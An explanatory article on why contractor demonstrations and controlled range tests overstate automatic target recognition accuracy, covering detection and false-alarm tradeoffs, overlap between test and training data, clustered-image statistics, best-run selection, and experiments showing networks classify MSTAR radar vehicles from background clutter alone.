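# Contractor Demonstrations, Controlled Test Ranges and Inflated Claims for Automatic Target Recognition

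## What a target recognition claim says and how it is tested

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects objects of military interest in sensor data and assigns them to target types, with or without a person checking the result. The data usually come from a thermal camera, a television camera, a laser radar or a synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes and so works at night and through cloud. Armed forces want the software because their sensors collect more imagery than analysts can look at and pilots have little time to pick out a vehicle on a small screen. Dougherty (2005), in *Automatic Target Recognition*, a study for the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, traced the technique to image-matching devices of the early 1960s. The study listed only a few systems that had reached the field after more than thirty years of investment,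 all with narrow jobs, including the map-matching guidance of cruise missiles and the radar of the Longbow Apache helicopter.

Critics argue that many of the successes reported between the 1980s and the 2010s came from favorable tests, with familiar ranges, known vehicles, good weather, and viewing angles already in the training data. Here, a recognition claim means a stated rate of detection or identification, together with the conditions of the measurement.

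### From an image to the name of a vehicle

Comparing every patch of a large image with every known vehicle would take too much computing, so the work runs in stages. In the usual arrangement, described by Dudgeon and Lacoss (1993) in *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition*, a simple, fast detector scans the whole image for small portions that might contain a target, such as a cluster of bright pixels. Slower recognition algorithms then examine those portions, discard the clutter (grass, trees, buildings, ordinary cars) and classify what remains. They may classify an object broadly as a tracked vehicle, more narrowly as a tank, or specifically as a T-72 tank. Schachter, in the textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures*, adds a still finer level called "fingerprinting", which identifies one particular vehicle.

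Target recognition software often names a vehicle by comparing it with a library of templates, which are images of known vehicles from known angles, and reporting the type whose template fits best. Other systems compare the vehicle with stored measurements, such as length and width, or with a geometric model from which they predict how a tank would look from the sensor's position. A neural network is trained on a set of labeled example images, with a procedure adjusting its internal parameters until its answers match the labels. The network doesn't store the images, but its answers depend on them much as a template system's answers depend on its library.

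In every version, performance depends on how much the stored material covers. A tank in a thermal image can be hotter or colder than the ground behind it, its outline changes with the viewing angle, its turret turns, and its barrel goes up and down. Each combination calls for data, and data are expensive: Schachter lists flight hours, rent for the test site, rent for foreign vehicles and pay for their drivers. In *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, a tutorial from the program whose radar images became the field's standard test set, Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) wrote that systems built on measured examples are confined to the scenarios in their reference database. They hoped that predictive models would loosen this limit. The limit can also matter unexpectedly. Dougherty mentions a program that collected its library at great expense during development and then updated the sensor before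 production, after which the old library worked less well.

### Three rates and a threshold

Most recognition claims are based on three numbers. The detection rate is the share of the targets present that the system finds. The false alarm rate is the number of wrong detections per unit of area searched, usually per square kilometer. The identification rate is the share of detected targets whose type the system identifies correctly.

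The first two rise and fall together. In an invented example, a test range of 100 square kilometers holds 50 target vehicles. The software gives every suspicious patch of the image a score from 0 to 100. The operator sets a threshold, and any patch that scores above it counts as a detection.

| Threshold | Targets detected (of 50) | Detection rate | False alarms | False alarms per km² | Share of detections that are real targets |
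|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | 40% | 2 | 0.02 | 91% |
| 75 | 35 | 70% | 20 | 0.2 | 64% |
| 60 | 45 | 90% | 150 | 1.5 | 23% |
| 40 | 49 | 98% | 1,200 | 12 | 4% |

The software is the same in every row. Its maker could truthfully advertise a detection rate of 98 percent, but an analyst working at that setting would have to check 1,249 detections to find 49 vehicles. Schachter gives the extreme example of a system that declares a target at every pixel, which has a detection rate of 100 percent. This is why Dougherty calls a claim "meaningless" if it gives the detection rate or the false alarm rate without the other.

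The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which radar engineers developed in the 1950s, plots the detection rate against false alarms for every possible threshold. Strictly, the horizontal axis is the probability of a false alarm, but ATR engineers often plot false alarms per square kilometer and still call the result a ROC curve. Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve. A better system has a higher curve, with more detections for the same false alarms. An easier test also produces a higher curve, and the plot alone can't show whether the system was better or the test was easier.

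Dougherty illustrates this with the example of telling boys from girls by height alone, counting everyone above some threshold as a boy. Among ordinary children the method makes many mistakes. If the boys all come from the basketball team and the girls from the gymnastics team, the ROC curve improves greatly, though the method has not changed. Schachter concludes that a ROC curve describes performance on its test set and does not predict performance on data of a different kind.

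A buyer who knows both rates also needs to know how thinly the targets will be spread. If the same 50 vehicles were spread over 10,000 square kilometers, with the threshold still at 60 and both rates unchanged, the software would still find 45 of them but would also raise 15,000 false alarms. About one detection in 334 would be real, compared with nearly one in four on the test range.

The identification rate can also mislead, because it counts only the vehicles the software has detected. Suppose that at the threshold of 60 the software correctly names 36 of the 45 vehicles it has detected, a rate of 80 percent. At 90 it detects only the 20 plainest vehicles and names 19 of them, a rate of 95 percent. Of all 50 vehicles on the range, the software found and named 72 percent in the first case and 38 percent in the second, so the higher identification rate came with the less useful result. A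 rate computed over real targets also doesn't measure how the software handles confusers, vehicles that resemble a target but are not on the target list. If the software labels a farm truck a missile launcher, testers will see the mistake only if they put farm trucks on the range. In Dougherty's judgment, most ATR testing left that question unexplored.

Results also depend on scoring rules, such as how close a reported detection must be to the target's true position. Schachter describes tests that excuse the system for missing certain targets, such as those behind obstacles or under camouflage nets. In video, one rock can set off thirty false alarms in a second, and someone must decide whether to count them as thirty or one. Very low false alarm rates are also hard to verify. Schachter estimates that to confirm a rate of 0.001 per square kilometer, testers would need to know the true contents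 of an area nearly the size of Connecticut. In the invented range above, even a run with no false alarms would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of 0.03.

### Who runs the tests

The company that builds a system tests it first. A contractor demonstration, meaning a test that this company largely plans, runs or scores, is useful for checking whether sensor, processor and software work together on a real aircraft, and for finding faults while they are still cheap to fix. Known vehicles in clear weather are sensible targets for this purpose, since a system that fails under those conditions does not need an expensive trial in fog. A success shows that the system can work, but not how often it will work elsewhere. The company also has an interest in a favorable result, because the demonstration helps it win the next contract. Schachter treats this as ordinary commerce,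 in which sellers describe their products in the best possible terms and the buyer has to arrange independent tests. Dougherty likewise found it natural for developers to be "overly enthusiastic", and recommended that the Air Force set up an independent body to certify ATR systems before buying them, as it already had for inertial guidance.

The government's program office, which manages the purchase, relies on developmental tests, usually run under controlled conditions, to check whether the system meets its technical specification. Engineers can learn how rain affects the detection rate, for example, by keeping the vehicles, the range and the viewing angle fixed. According to a Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems (2025), developmental testing should make a system ready for the operational tests that follow.

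Operational testers check whether soldiers can use a system in war. *Title 10 US Code* defines their work as field testing "under realistic combat conditions" by "typical military users". *Chapter 307* bars the contractor's employees from involvement in the operational tests of major programs, and *Title 10—Armed Forces § 4171* forbids a contractor that helped develop a system to set the criteria for data collection and performance assessment. Because these restrictions concern operational tests, a company may still plan and score its own demonstration.

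Auditors come last, and they mostly examine tests that others have run. The main one is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress and checks whether the evidence supports the decisions that officials based on it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the testers themselves and found that large staff cuts in 2025 had reduced the oversight capacity of the Pentagon's operational test office. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programs. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) put the cuts at nearly 100 civilian posts. According to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), the Pentagon also ended its public weapons testing reports in August 2026, which leaves outsiders with less evidence for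 checking a company's own figures.

### Four overlaps between test and training

The critics' argument is about how much a system's test data differ from the data used to develop it. As early as 1997, Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues, in *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts*, proposed performance measures meant to make evaluators consider explicitly how test data relate to training data. The critics' argument rests on four kinds of overlap between the two.

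- **Place.** Developers collect training images on a range, and testers later park vehicles on the same range. The soil, roads and tree lines repeat, so the software may gain from having learned the ground.
- **Target set.** The test uses the same vehicle types as the training data, sometimes the very same vehicles with the same dents and hatch positions, and few confusers or none.
- **Weather.** Training and test share a season, a sky and a time of day. For a thermal camera this matters a good deal, since a tank that stands out as warm at one hour can be colder than the ground at another.
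- **Collection geometry.** The sensor looks at the vehicles from the same distance, the same sides and the same depression angle, which is the angle below the horizontal at which it looks down.

One week of flights over one range can produce all four at once. It is then hard to tell which of them raised the score, or by how much.

Some overlap between training and test data is defensible. Schachter points out that a performance claim has a statistical basis only if both sets are random samples from the same population. The textbook's example of an unfair test is one where developers receive night images for training and are then tested on day images. Giving developers the target list in advance is not cheating either, because armies also have intelligence about an enemy's vehicles. The critics would answer that war will produce the same mismatch that Schachter calls unfair. Both positions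 make sense because tests can serve two purposes, which Schachter also distinguishes. A competition between companies should be fair, with equal access to data for all, while a prediction about combat needs test conditions that represent combat, down to the vibration of the aircraft and the dead bugs on the window in front of the sensor. A fair competition can therefore still predict very little about combat. How much an overlap damages a claim depends on the intended use, and it matters less for a camera that guards one airfield and sees the same ground every day than for a missile.

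### Easy, dependent or misreported

Critics of ATR tests often fail to separate three charges that need different evidence. One is that a test was easy because the ground was open, the air was clear, and the tanks had no camouflage and nothing similar-looking nearby. To support this charge, a critic compares the test conditions with those expected in use. An easy test can still be entirely independent, as when an outside laboratory scores a system using only images of tanks on bare desert, none of which its developers have seen.

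A hard test can still lack independence. If the test vehicles are half hidden in a forest, but the developers trained the system on data from that forest, or took the same test ten times and adjusted the software after each attempt, the score overstates how well the system will do in another forest. Schachter lists repeated attempts, and "blind" data that some participants have already seen, among the things that spoil a competitive test. Checking for this problem requires either records of what data the developers had and when, or a new test on data that an independent evaluator has withheld from them.

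Misreporting means giving a misleading account of the test. A company may leave out the false alarm rate, drop the runs that went badly, or describe a rehearsed demonstration as a trial under realistic conditions. Showing this requires the original test records and someone with the authority to demand them. Misreporting is also the only one of the three charges that by itself implies the reporter did something wrong, because an engineer who runs an easy test on familiar vehicles and says so has not misled anyone.

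## How a favorable test raises the score

Ordinary statistical effects can make a recognition system score far above its later performance in the field, even if its developers never saw the test data and reported their results honestly. An easy mix of test conditions raises the expected score, and so does reporting only the best of several runs. Repeated images of the same vehicles and very short runs don't change the expected score, but they make a lucky result look reliable.

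### An easy mix of conditions

A score is an average over whatever conditions the testers chose. With two conditions, where *w* is the share of easy images in the test,

score = *w* × (rate in easy conditions) + (1 − *w*) × (rate in hard conditions).

Suppose a system is right 95 percent of the time in easy conditions and 60 percent of the time in hard ones. If 90 percent of the test images are easy, it scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 percent. If only 30 percent are easy, it scores 70.5 percent. The 21-point difference comes entirely from the choice of images. Overfitting, which means learning details that do not carry over to new cases, does not contribute, because 95 and 60 percent are the system's true rates on images that no developer has seen.

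The mix of conditions can also put competing companies in the wrong order. A rival system that is right 85 percent of the time in both conditions scores 6.5 points below the first system on the easy test and 14.5 points above it on the hard one. A buyer can recompute the score for any mix the army expects to meet, but only if the two rates are reported separately. Recomputing doesn't help with a condition that wasn't tested.

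The same average applies to Dougherty's example of telling boys from girls by height, where the boys tested are basketball players and the girls are gymnasts. Among ordinary boys and girls, a threshold of six feet one inch picks out 20 percent of the boys and wrongly counts 1 percent of the girls as boys. If, to use invented figures, 80 percent of the basketball players and none of the gymnasts are above that height, the detection rate rises from 20 to 80 percent and the false alarms disappear. If only half the boys are basketball players and the rest are ordinary boys, the detection rate is 50 percent, the average of 20 and 80.

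The choice of gymnasts affects the score as much as the choice of basketball players. Tall boys raise the detection rate, and short girls remove the false alarms, as bare desert does for software that looks for tanks. An evaluator who checks only whether the targets were realistic will therefore miss how an easy background reduces false alarms.

Conditions in target recognition vary so widely that a test's score depends heavily on the mix it includes. Dudgeon (1998), in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, a study from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, objected to the phrase "the ATR problem" because there is a spectrum of such problems. At the easy end, the software looks for a vehicle of known appearance against a uniform, well-understood background, and simple template matching already gave good results. At the hard end, the vehicles vary in appearance, are partly hidden, and share the scene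 with many other man-made objects. A program of that period could truthfully report a high success rate on easy problems while the hard ones remained unsolved.

### Many images of few vehicles

Two hundred test images may be weaker evidence than they seem, because they may show only ten vehicles. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, scorers usually count the same vehicle as a new target in every image where it appears. Higdon (2001), in *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, found that evaluators usually calculated their confidence intervals from the binomial distribution. That distribution treats every opportunity for a detection as an independent trial, so an evaluator who follows both practices treats 200 images of ten vehicles as 200 independent trials.

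The trials aren't independent, because a tank with an unusually hot exhaust is easy to find in all of its images. Survey statisticians have long corrected for this kind of grouping, and Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, applied their correction to the scores of text classifiers. For *n* images, with *m* images of each vehicle,

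effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*).

The correlation *r* measures how closely the results agree across images of the same vehicle. At *r* = 0, a correct result on one image of a tank does not help predict the result on another. If *r* is 1, the software gets either all the images of a given tank right or all of them wrong. In a hypothetical test with 200 images of ten vehicles, there are 20 images per vehicle, so *m* is 20. If *r* is 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, and the 200 images provide about as much information as 19 independent trials.

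| Correlation *r* (invented) | Effective trials from 200 images of 10 vehicles | 95% interval around a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 85% to 93% |
| 0.1 | 69 | 81% to 95% |
| 0.25 | 35 | 76% to 96% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 69% to 97% |
| 1 | 10 | 60% to 98% |

The intervals come from the Wilson formula, which performed well in Anglin's simulations. They are still somewhat too narrow because they leave out a further correction that Anglin recommends when the number of groups is small. With ten vehicles, that correction cuts the 19 effective trials to about 14. Small grouped tests are hard to analyze even for people who know about the problem. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on testing language models, only one of the methods compared, a Bayesian method with the grouping built into its model, gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

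More flights over the same vehicles hardly help. As the number of images per vehicle grows, the effective number of trials approaches a limit equal to the number of vehicles divided by *r*, which here is 10 / 0.5 = 20. Spreading the original 200 images over 40 vehicles, five images each, would give the equivalent of 67 trials.

Repeated looks at the same vehicles don't by themselves raise the average score. They can raise it if those vehicles also appear in the training data, since the software may be helped by having learned one tank's dents and fittings. Anglin warns of the same problem with texts by one person, and advises putting all of that person's texts in either training or testing. The advice doesn't apply if the classifier will be used only on people whose texts it was trained on. A military equivalent would be a camera that watches only its own side's trucks. Backgrounds that recur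 from image to image create the same two problems as recurring vehicles.

### Perfect records in short runs

A system that detects 90 percent of targets will often find ten out of ten in a demonstration, a result that looks conclusive. The chance of ten straight successes is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent.

To find out how low the true rate could plausibly be, a statistician looks for the rate at which a perfect record would turn up only one time in twenty. For *n* successes in *n* trials, this one-sided 95 percent lower bound is

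lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*).

For ten trials that is 0.741, so ten out of ten supports a claim of only "at least about 74 percent". Thirty out of thirty supports 90 percent, and a claim of 95 percent takes 59 successes without a miss. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same reasoning for safety tests of AI models, where ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent takes 299 trials without a failure.

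The formula that ATR evaluators commonly used to calculate confidence intervals fails when the observed rate is 100 percent. As Higdon sets it out, the interval's width depends on the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the observed rate. When *p* is 1, the width is zero, which implies that there is no uncertainty even if the test included only ten targets. The formula also does badly near 100 percent. Anglin simulated samples of fewer than 50 observations with high true rates and found that intervals of this type, which should contain the true rate 95 percent of the time, often did so less than 90 percent of the time, and in some cases 60 percent or less.

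Even the 74 percent lower bound assumes ten independent trials. If the aircraft made five passes over each of two tanks, and every pass over the same tank was certain to end the same way, the demonstration contained only two trials, and the lower bound falls to 22 percent. The bound also applies only to the conditions of that day, so ten hits on open ground are no evidence about tanks under trees.

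### Reporting the best run

Scores vary from run to run, and anyone who reports the highest will on average report too much. Take an invented system with a true detection rate of 70 percent that goes through five runs, each with 20 new targets. A typical run gives 14 hits. The best of the five gives a little over 16 on average, or roughly 82 percent. A useful approximation is

expected best score ≈ *p* + *c* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

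where *p* is the true rate, *n* is the number of targets in each run, and *c* depends on the number of runs. For five runs *c* is 1.16. The square root here comes to about 10 percentage points, so the choice of the best run adds about 12. The chance that a single run reaches 85 percent is only 11 percent, but the chance that at least one of five does so is 43 percent.

Scores from longer runs vary less by chance, so picking the best run inflates the result less. If each run had 200 independent targets, the best of five would average about 74 percent. But if each run consisted of 200 images of ten new vehicles, with a correlation of 0.5 between results for the same vehicle, its score would vary about as much as that of a run of 19 independent trials, and the best of five would average close to 82 percent again. Repeated looks at the same vehicles can therefore raise a reported score after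 all, because they make scores vary more between runs and only the best run is reported.

Selection can raise a score even when no company hides its failures. Engineers select when they try several settings and keep the one that did best on the available images, as do AI developers when they choose among variants of a model. A buyer can also select without noticing. Suppose five companies with equally good systems, each with a true rate of 70 percent, take a 20-target test, and the buyer gives the contract to the highest scorer. The winner's score will average about 82 percent, but the delivered system will find 70 percent of its targets, even though every company told the truth. The buyer can correct this by testing the winner once more on new targets and using only that result, which is cheap by the standards of weapons programs.

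All of this assumes that the system stayed the same and that each run used new targets. If a company adjusts the system and retests it on the same images, its score benefits from overfitting as well as luck. Schachter notes that the software typically does not retain test data unless someone programs it to, but its engineers know which images it got wrong.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

These calculations don't show how large the effects were in any real program. Estimating that would require the share of test images in each condition, the system's rate in each, the correlation between images of the same vehicle, and the number of unreported runs. Published recognition claims rarely include all of this. A reported 91.5 percent could come from the invented system above, which drops to 60 percent in hard conditions, or from one that scores 91.5 percent in every condition. A test can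 also understate a system's performance if most of the test images are hard but the system will mostly be used in easy conditions.

The correlation is especially hard to guess. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of grouping on three standard tests of language models, in which several questions concern the same passage or translate the same problem. Accounting for grouping tripled the standard error on one test but raised it by only 10 percent on another. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which names language models mention in their answers, groups of 20 observations had a correlation of 0.258, so 2,400 observations gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. These figures make it likely that grouping matters for vehicles too, but they can't be used to estimate the correlation for a tank.

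In radar images, echoes from neighboring surfaces interfere and produce a grainy pattern called speckle, and Dudgeon notes that changing the viewing angle by a few degrees alters it considerably. Two images of the same tank may therefore differ more than one would expect, which should lower the correlation. But a toolbox or fuel drum that stays in the same place on the hull in all the images should raise it. Which effect is stronger will depend on the software and the angles flown.

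Evaluators inside the field had a similar difficulty. Schachter observes that published confidence bounds for ATR generally lack a rigorous statistical model to justify them, and that even sound bounds would apply only to a closed experiment. Higdon wanted to compare test methods on new data but had no opportunity to collect any, so he simulated the results. The statistical argument is reason enough to doubt an unexplained high score, but it can't replace the missing records or a second test.

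### Why developers start with easy tests

A developer who wants to know why a system fails has good reason to begin with a known vehicle on open ground. If the first trial combines night, rain, camouflage and a turned turret, and the system misses the tank, any one or any combination of the four could be the cause, which leaves 15 possible explanations. According to Higdon, testers commonly changed one thing at a time. The testers photograph a T-72 tank on grass with its turret facing forward, then turn the turret by 30 degrees and photograph it again. They turn the turret back before changing anything else. If the detection rate is lower on the second set of images, the turned turret is the likely cause.

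According to Schachter, to establish that sunlight causes an error, testers must find both that the error occurs in daytime images and that it goes away at night. They might then test every hour of the day, with and without cloud. Such testing requires control over the scene that no realistic exercise can offer.

An easy test can also show that no software will help. Dudgeon gives the example of two types of vehicle that cannot be told apart in a given sensor's data. Paying for a better algorithm would waste money, and the army would need a different sensor. A test in the open can settle this early, whereas a failure in a forest could be blamed on the trees. Dudgeon therefore recommended a standard series of nested problems, each more complex than the one before, for developing methods that predict ATR performance.

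Experience outside target recognition supports testing in stages. GAO's *Best Practices* (2000) compared military programs with commercial firms and found that the firms exposed problems earlier by checking a product's maturity at three levels and at set times. This spared them much of what GAO called "late-cycle churn", the scramble to fix a serious fault discovered near the end of development. In December 2025 GAO again reported that leading companies use iterative testing to bring complex systems to market quickly, and recommended that the Pentagon make more use of their practices.

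Changing one factor at a time leaves combinations untested. Suppose a system finds 95 percent of tanks in the open, 85 percent under camouflage nets, and 85 percent behind earth banks. An engineer who adds the two losses will expect 75 percent for tanks with both, but the true figure might be 45, because the net hides the outline and the bank hides the tracks that the software could otherwise use. Higdon therefore recommended factorial designs, which test factors in combination. With three factors that are either present or absent, the one-at-a-time method needs four sets of images and a full factorial design needs eight. Half of the full design also needs only four sets and includes combinations, but it cannot separate the effect of one factor from the joint effect of the other two. It therefore makes sense to vary single factors while engineers are still looking for faults, and to test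 combinations before anyone quotes a detection rate for use in the field.

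## Experiments on images from the same test range

Arithmetic shows that a favorable test can inflate a score, but measuring how much takes an experiment. A shared location is the easiest to isolate of the four overlaps between test and training data. An experimenter blanks out the vehicle in every image, leaves the ground around it, and counts how many images the software still labels correctly. Researchers have run versions of this background-only control since at least 2005, nearly always on the same public set of radar images.

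### The MSTAR images

The set comes from the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition program (MSTAR), run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. According to *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)* by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, the program collected the images near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996, both times with a radar from Sandia National Laboratory that resolved details about 30 centimeters across. Most of the public release consists of "chips", small cutouts with one vehicle in the center.

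The standard test has ten vehicle types: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70 armored vehicles, a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. Developers train their software on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. On flat ground, this small change lengthens the radar shadow of a vehicle 2.5 meters high from 8.2 to 9.3 meters.

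*Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) notes that the standard test images show the same vehicles, by serial number, as the training images. The larger version of the test has 3,671 training images and 3,203 test images but only 14 vehicles: three BMP-2s, three T-72s and one of each other type.

Neural networks now score about 99 percent on MSTAR. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of studies on target recognition in synthetic aperture radar images still rely on it. Researchers have thus worked for 25 years on a test whose images and answers they all have. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) lists this as a flaw, because it leaves open how well the methods would do on unknown images. It also lists the strong correlation between background and vehicle type,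 which means software can score well even when the target is absent.

### How grass can identify a tank

Suppose a BTR-70 stands on tall, wet grass and a T-62 stands on short, dry grass a few hundred meters away. An aircraft images both from every side, first at 17 degrees for the training set and then at 15 degrees for the test set. The two patches of grass return different radar echoes, so every training image labeled "BTR-70" has one kind of background and every training image labeled "T-62" has another. The grass distinguishes the two labels as well as the vehicles do, so a network may learn either. A network that learned the grass would still classify the test images correctly, because they show the same two patches.

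The real MSTAR backgrounds look alike to a person because they are all flat grassland. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the height, density and water content of the vegetation can still change the radar echo. Nobody outside the program can fully trace the differences because the collection details that might explain them are not public.

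Geography may explain a little of the accuracy that software achieves from the background alone. The image counts that Wise and colleagues published indicate that the BMP-2s, the BTR-60, the BTR-70 and the T-72s of the standard test came from Alabama and the other six types from Florida. Software that could distinguish only the two sites, and always named the most common type at each, would be right on 27 percent of the test images, compared with at most 18 percent if it named the same type every time. A background-only score far above 27 percent would therefore mean that the background also helps distinguish vehicle types within at least one site.

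The Air Force laboratory knew about part of the problem. In its AdaptSAPS package, a set of practice missions built from MSTAR images, it told researchers not to let their software combine prior knowledge of the collections with the site, time or coordinates in the image files. But this rule applied to the file headers and couldn't remove information that was also in the pixels.

### Early warnings about shared ground

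*ATR of battlefield targets by SAR* (Schumacher and Rosenbach, 2004) compared classification results on MSTAR with those on radar images from the British company QinetiQ. According to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), that paper and another by Schumacher and Schiller (2005) showed that several recognition methods scored highly by exploiting clutter identical in the training and test images. Both papers warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions.

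Liu and colleagues describe the QinetiQ images as showing nine types of vehicle, off center and in stronger clutter. If a method does worse on these images than on MSTAR, the different ground is only one possible reason, because the vehicles and the way the images were collected also differ.

Neural networks had the same weakness. Shaya reports that Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained a network on MSTAR clutter alone and that it reached more than 40 percent accuracy.

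One remedy is to train and test on data from separate collections. Blanking out the background is cheaper, but it removes only one of the things a single collection holds constant. A second collection, made on different ground on another day, also changes the soil moisture and the exact flight path, and can include other vehicles of the same type.

### Which parts of the image trained networks use

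A background-only score shows that the background contains identifying information, but not that software trained on whole images uses it. Heiligers and Huizing (2018), whose work Shaya summarizes, examined this with a technique that highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's answer. Their network was right 97.6 percent of the time, and it relied on the clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2021), Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on ordinary MSTAR images, then blacked out the target, its radar shadow or the clutter in the test images only.

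| Visible in the test image | Accuracy over ten types |
|---|---|
| Everything | 98% |
| Target and clutter | 65% |
| Target and shadow | 33% |
| Target only | 34% |
| Clutter and shadow | 27% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the clutter reduced the network's accuracy almost as much as hiding the target. The network recognized 99 percent of the anti-aircraft guns from the target alone, but only 6 percent of the BTR-70s. It correctly labeled 70 percent of the BTR-70 images from the clutter alone, which Belloni and colleagues attribute to the correlated backgrounds. The clutter-only figure for the truck was 97 percent, but this may mean less because the network may have defaulted to "truck" whenever it was unsure.

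The 34 percent reflects both the information lost with the ground and the effect of the black patch that replaced it, because the network had never seen an image with large black areas. Even hiding the shadow, which is nearly black to begin with, cut accuracy from 98 to 65 percent. The experiment therefore measures how much this particular network's accuracy falls when a region is blacked out, not what share of vehicles can be recognized without the ground.

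Li and colleagues tried to divide the credit between the three regions more evenly. They used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for splitting a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the clutter *C*, the target *T* and the shadow *S*, and the payoff *v* is the network's score for the correct vehicle type when only some regions are visible. The clutter's share is the average gain from adding it, over every order in which the regions could appear:

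⅓ [*v*(*C*) − *v*(none)] + ⅙ [*v*(*C*,*T*) − *v*(*T*)] + ⅙ [*v*(*C*,*S*) − *v*(*S*)] + ⅓ [*v*(*C*,*T*,*S*) − *v*(*T*,*S*)]

Across eight networks, the clutter received between 27 and 50 percent of the credit. A small network called AM-CNN, with a test accuracy of 97 percent, gave 53 percent of the credit to the target and 27 percent to the clutter. The larger ConvNeXt-Tiny, with a test accuracy of 98 percent, gave 27 percent to the target and 50 percent to the clutter. A buyer who saw only the accuracies would slightly prefer ConvNeXt-Tiny, even though it depended more on the clutter.

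Li and colleagues also looked for the cue in the clutter that the networks were using. One candidate was the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground. The ratio differed between vehicle types in the same way in the training and test images. When they rescaled the clutter so that the ratio varied randomly within the same narrow range for every type, the clutter contributed a smaller share to the networks' classifications. The large networks still relied on the clutter. The remaining cue was probably its texture, since rescaling changes the ground's brightness but not its pattern.

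These shares are rough. They depend on what the experimenter puts in place of a hidden region, which here was faint random noise. The outlines of the regions came from computer models of the vehicles and didn't always fit the real images, so some of the vehicle's echo may have counted as clutter. The brightness ratio also depends on the vehicle as well as the ground, because a vehicle that reflects strongly raises it on any surface.

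### Training without the vehicle

Unfamiliar black patches stop being a problem if the training images contain the same kind of patch, so Shaya trained a separate network on each version of the images. Each network was a ConvNeXt-Small, a modern design, pretrained on ordinary photographs. Every result is an average over three training runs.

The background-only version covered the center of each 128-by-128-pixel chip with a black square. The target-only version showed only the area inside that square. Shaya also adjusted the contrast of each image using only the visible pixels. Otherwise, a very bright tank would have made the ground around it look darker, leaving a trace of the hidden vehicle in the background.

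On full MSTAR images the network scored 99.1 percent. It scored 74.9 percent when a square 64 pixels wide covered the vehicle, and 73.3 percent when the square was 96 pixels wide and left a frame of ground only 16 pixels wide. Both scores are far above the 27 percent available from knowing the site, so the ground must also differ between vehicles at the same site. If the network had relied on the vehicle's shadow or stray reflections from its hull, widening the square should have lowered the score sharply. The class information seems to be spread throughout the clutter.

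A small network trained from scratch showed the same effect, though less clearly, so the shortcut is not limited to large modern networks. The small network scored 80.6 percent on full images, 61.8 percent with the 96-pixel square in place and 39.9 percent when only an eight-pixel frame remained.

The three runs on full images differed by only about 0.1 points, but that difference reflects only the randomness in training. All three used the same 14 vehicles on the same ground, so it doesn't measure how much the result would vary with other vehicles.

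### A newer set with the same weakness

Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology intended ATRNet-STAR, also known as NUDT4MSTAR, as a harder replacement for MSTAR, whose idealized conditions and saturated scores they criticized. They used a drone-mounted radar to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes: a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. The vehicles are off center in their image chips. The public release holds 97,375 images, and the published total of 194,324 counts each of them twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

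Its basic test, however, divides the images at random, with 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing, so all five scenes appear in both sets. The radar also recorded every view in four polarizations (combinations of the directions in which the waves vibrate when sent and received), and each became a separate image. For any test image, a random division leaves a 97 percent chance that the training set includes at least one of the other three images of the same vehicle on the same ground from the same angle. Shaya trained on fewer images to save computing, which lowers that chance to about 65 percent.

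Again, the network could often identify the vehicle type from the background alone. Shaya's network scored 90.8 percent on full images and 63.3 percent with the vehicle removed, while random guessing among 40 types would score 2.5 percent. The wider variety of scenes did not prevent this, because the random division put images of each scene in both the training and test sets.

Because the vehicles were off-center, the black square had to follow them, and its position differed from chip to chip. If buses tended to sit near the left edge and cars near the right, a network could identify the vehicle from the position of the square without using the ground. Shaya therefore trained another network on the mask alone, a map of which pixels were hidden, with no radar image. This mask-position control scored 5.2 percent. That is about twice the chance level, so the position of the vehicle carried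 a little information, but far too little to explain 63.3 percent. The mask also contained no information about the vehicle's length, since every square was the same size. MSTAR needed no such control because its vehicles are centered and every mask is identical.

Without the control, a skeptic could have dismissed the result as a by-product of the masking. The opposite mistake is just as possible in target recognition generally, because the way an experimenter removes one cue can add another.

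### Moving to new ground

ATRNet-STAR also has an official scene-change split, in which developers train on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and test on the city, the factory and the woodland. In tests by Liu and colleagues, ten recognition methods scored between 12.9 and 33.6 percent on this split, although several of them exceeded 90 percent on the random split.

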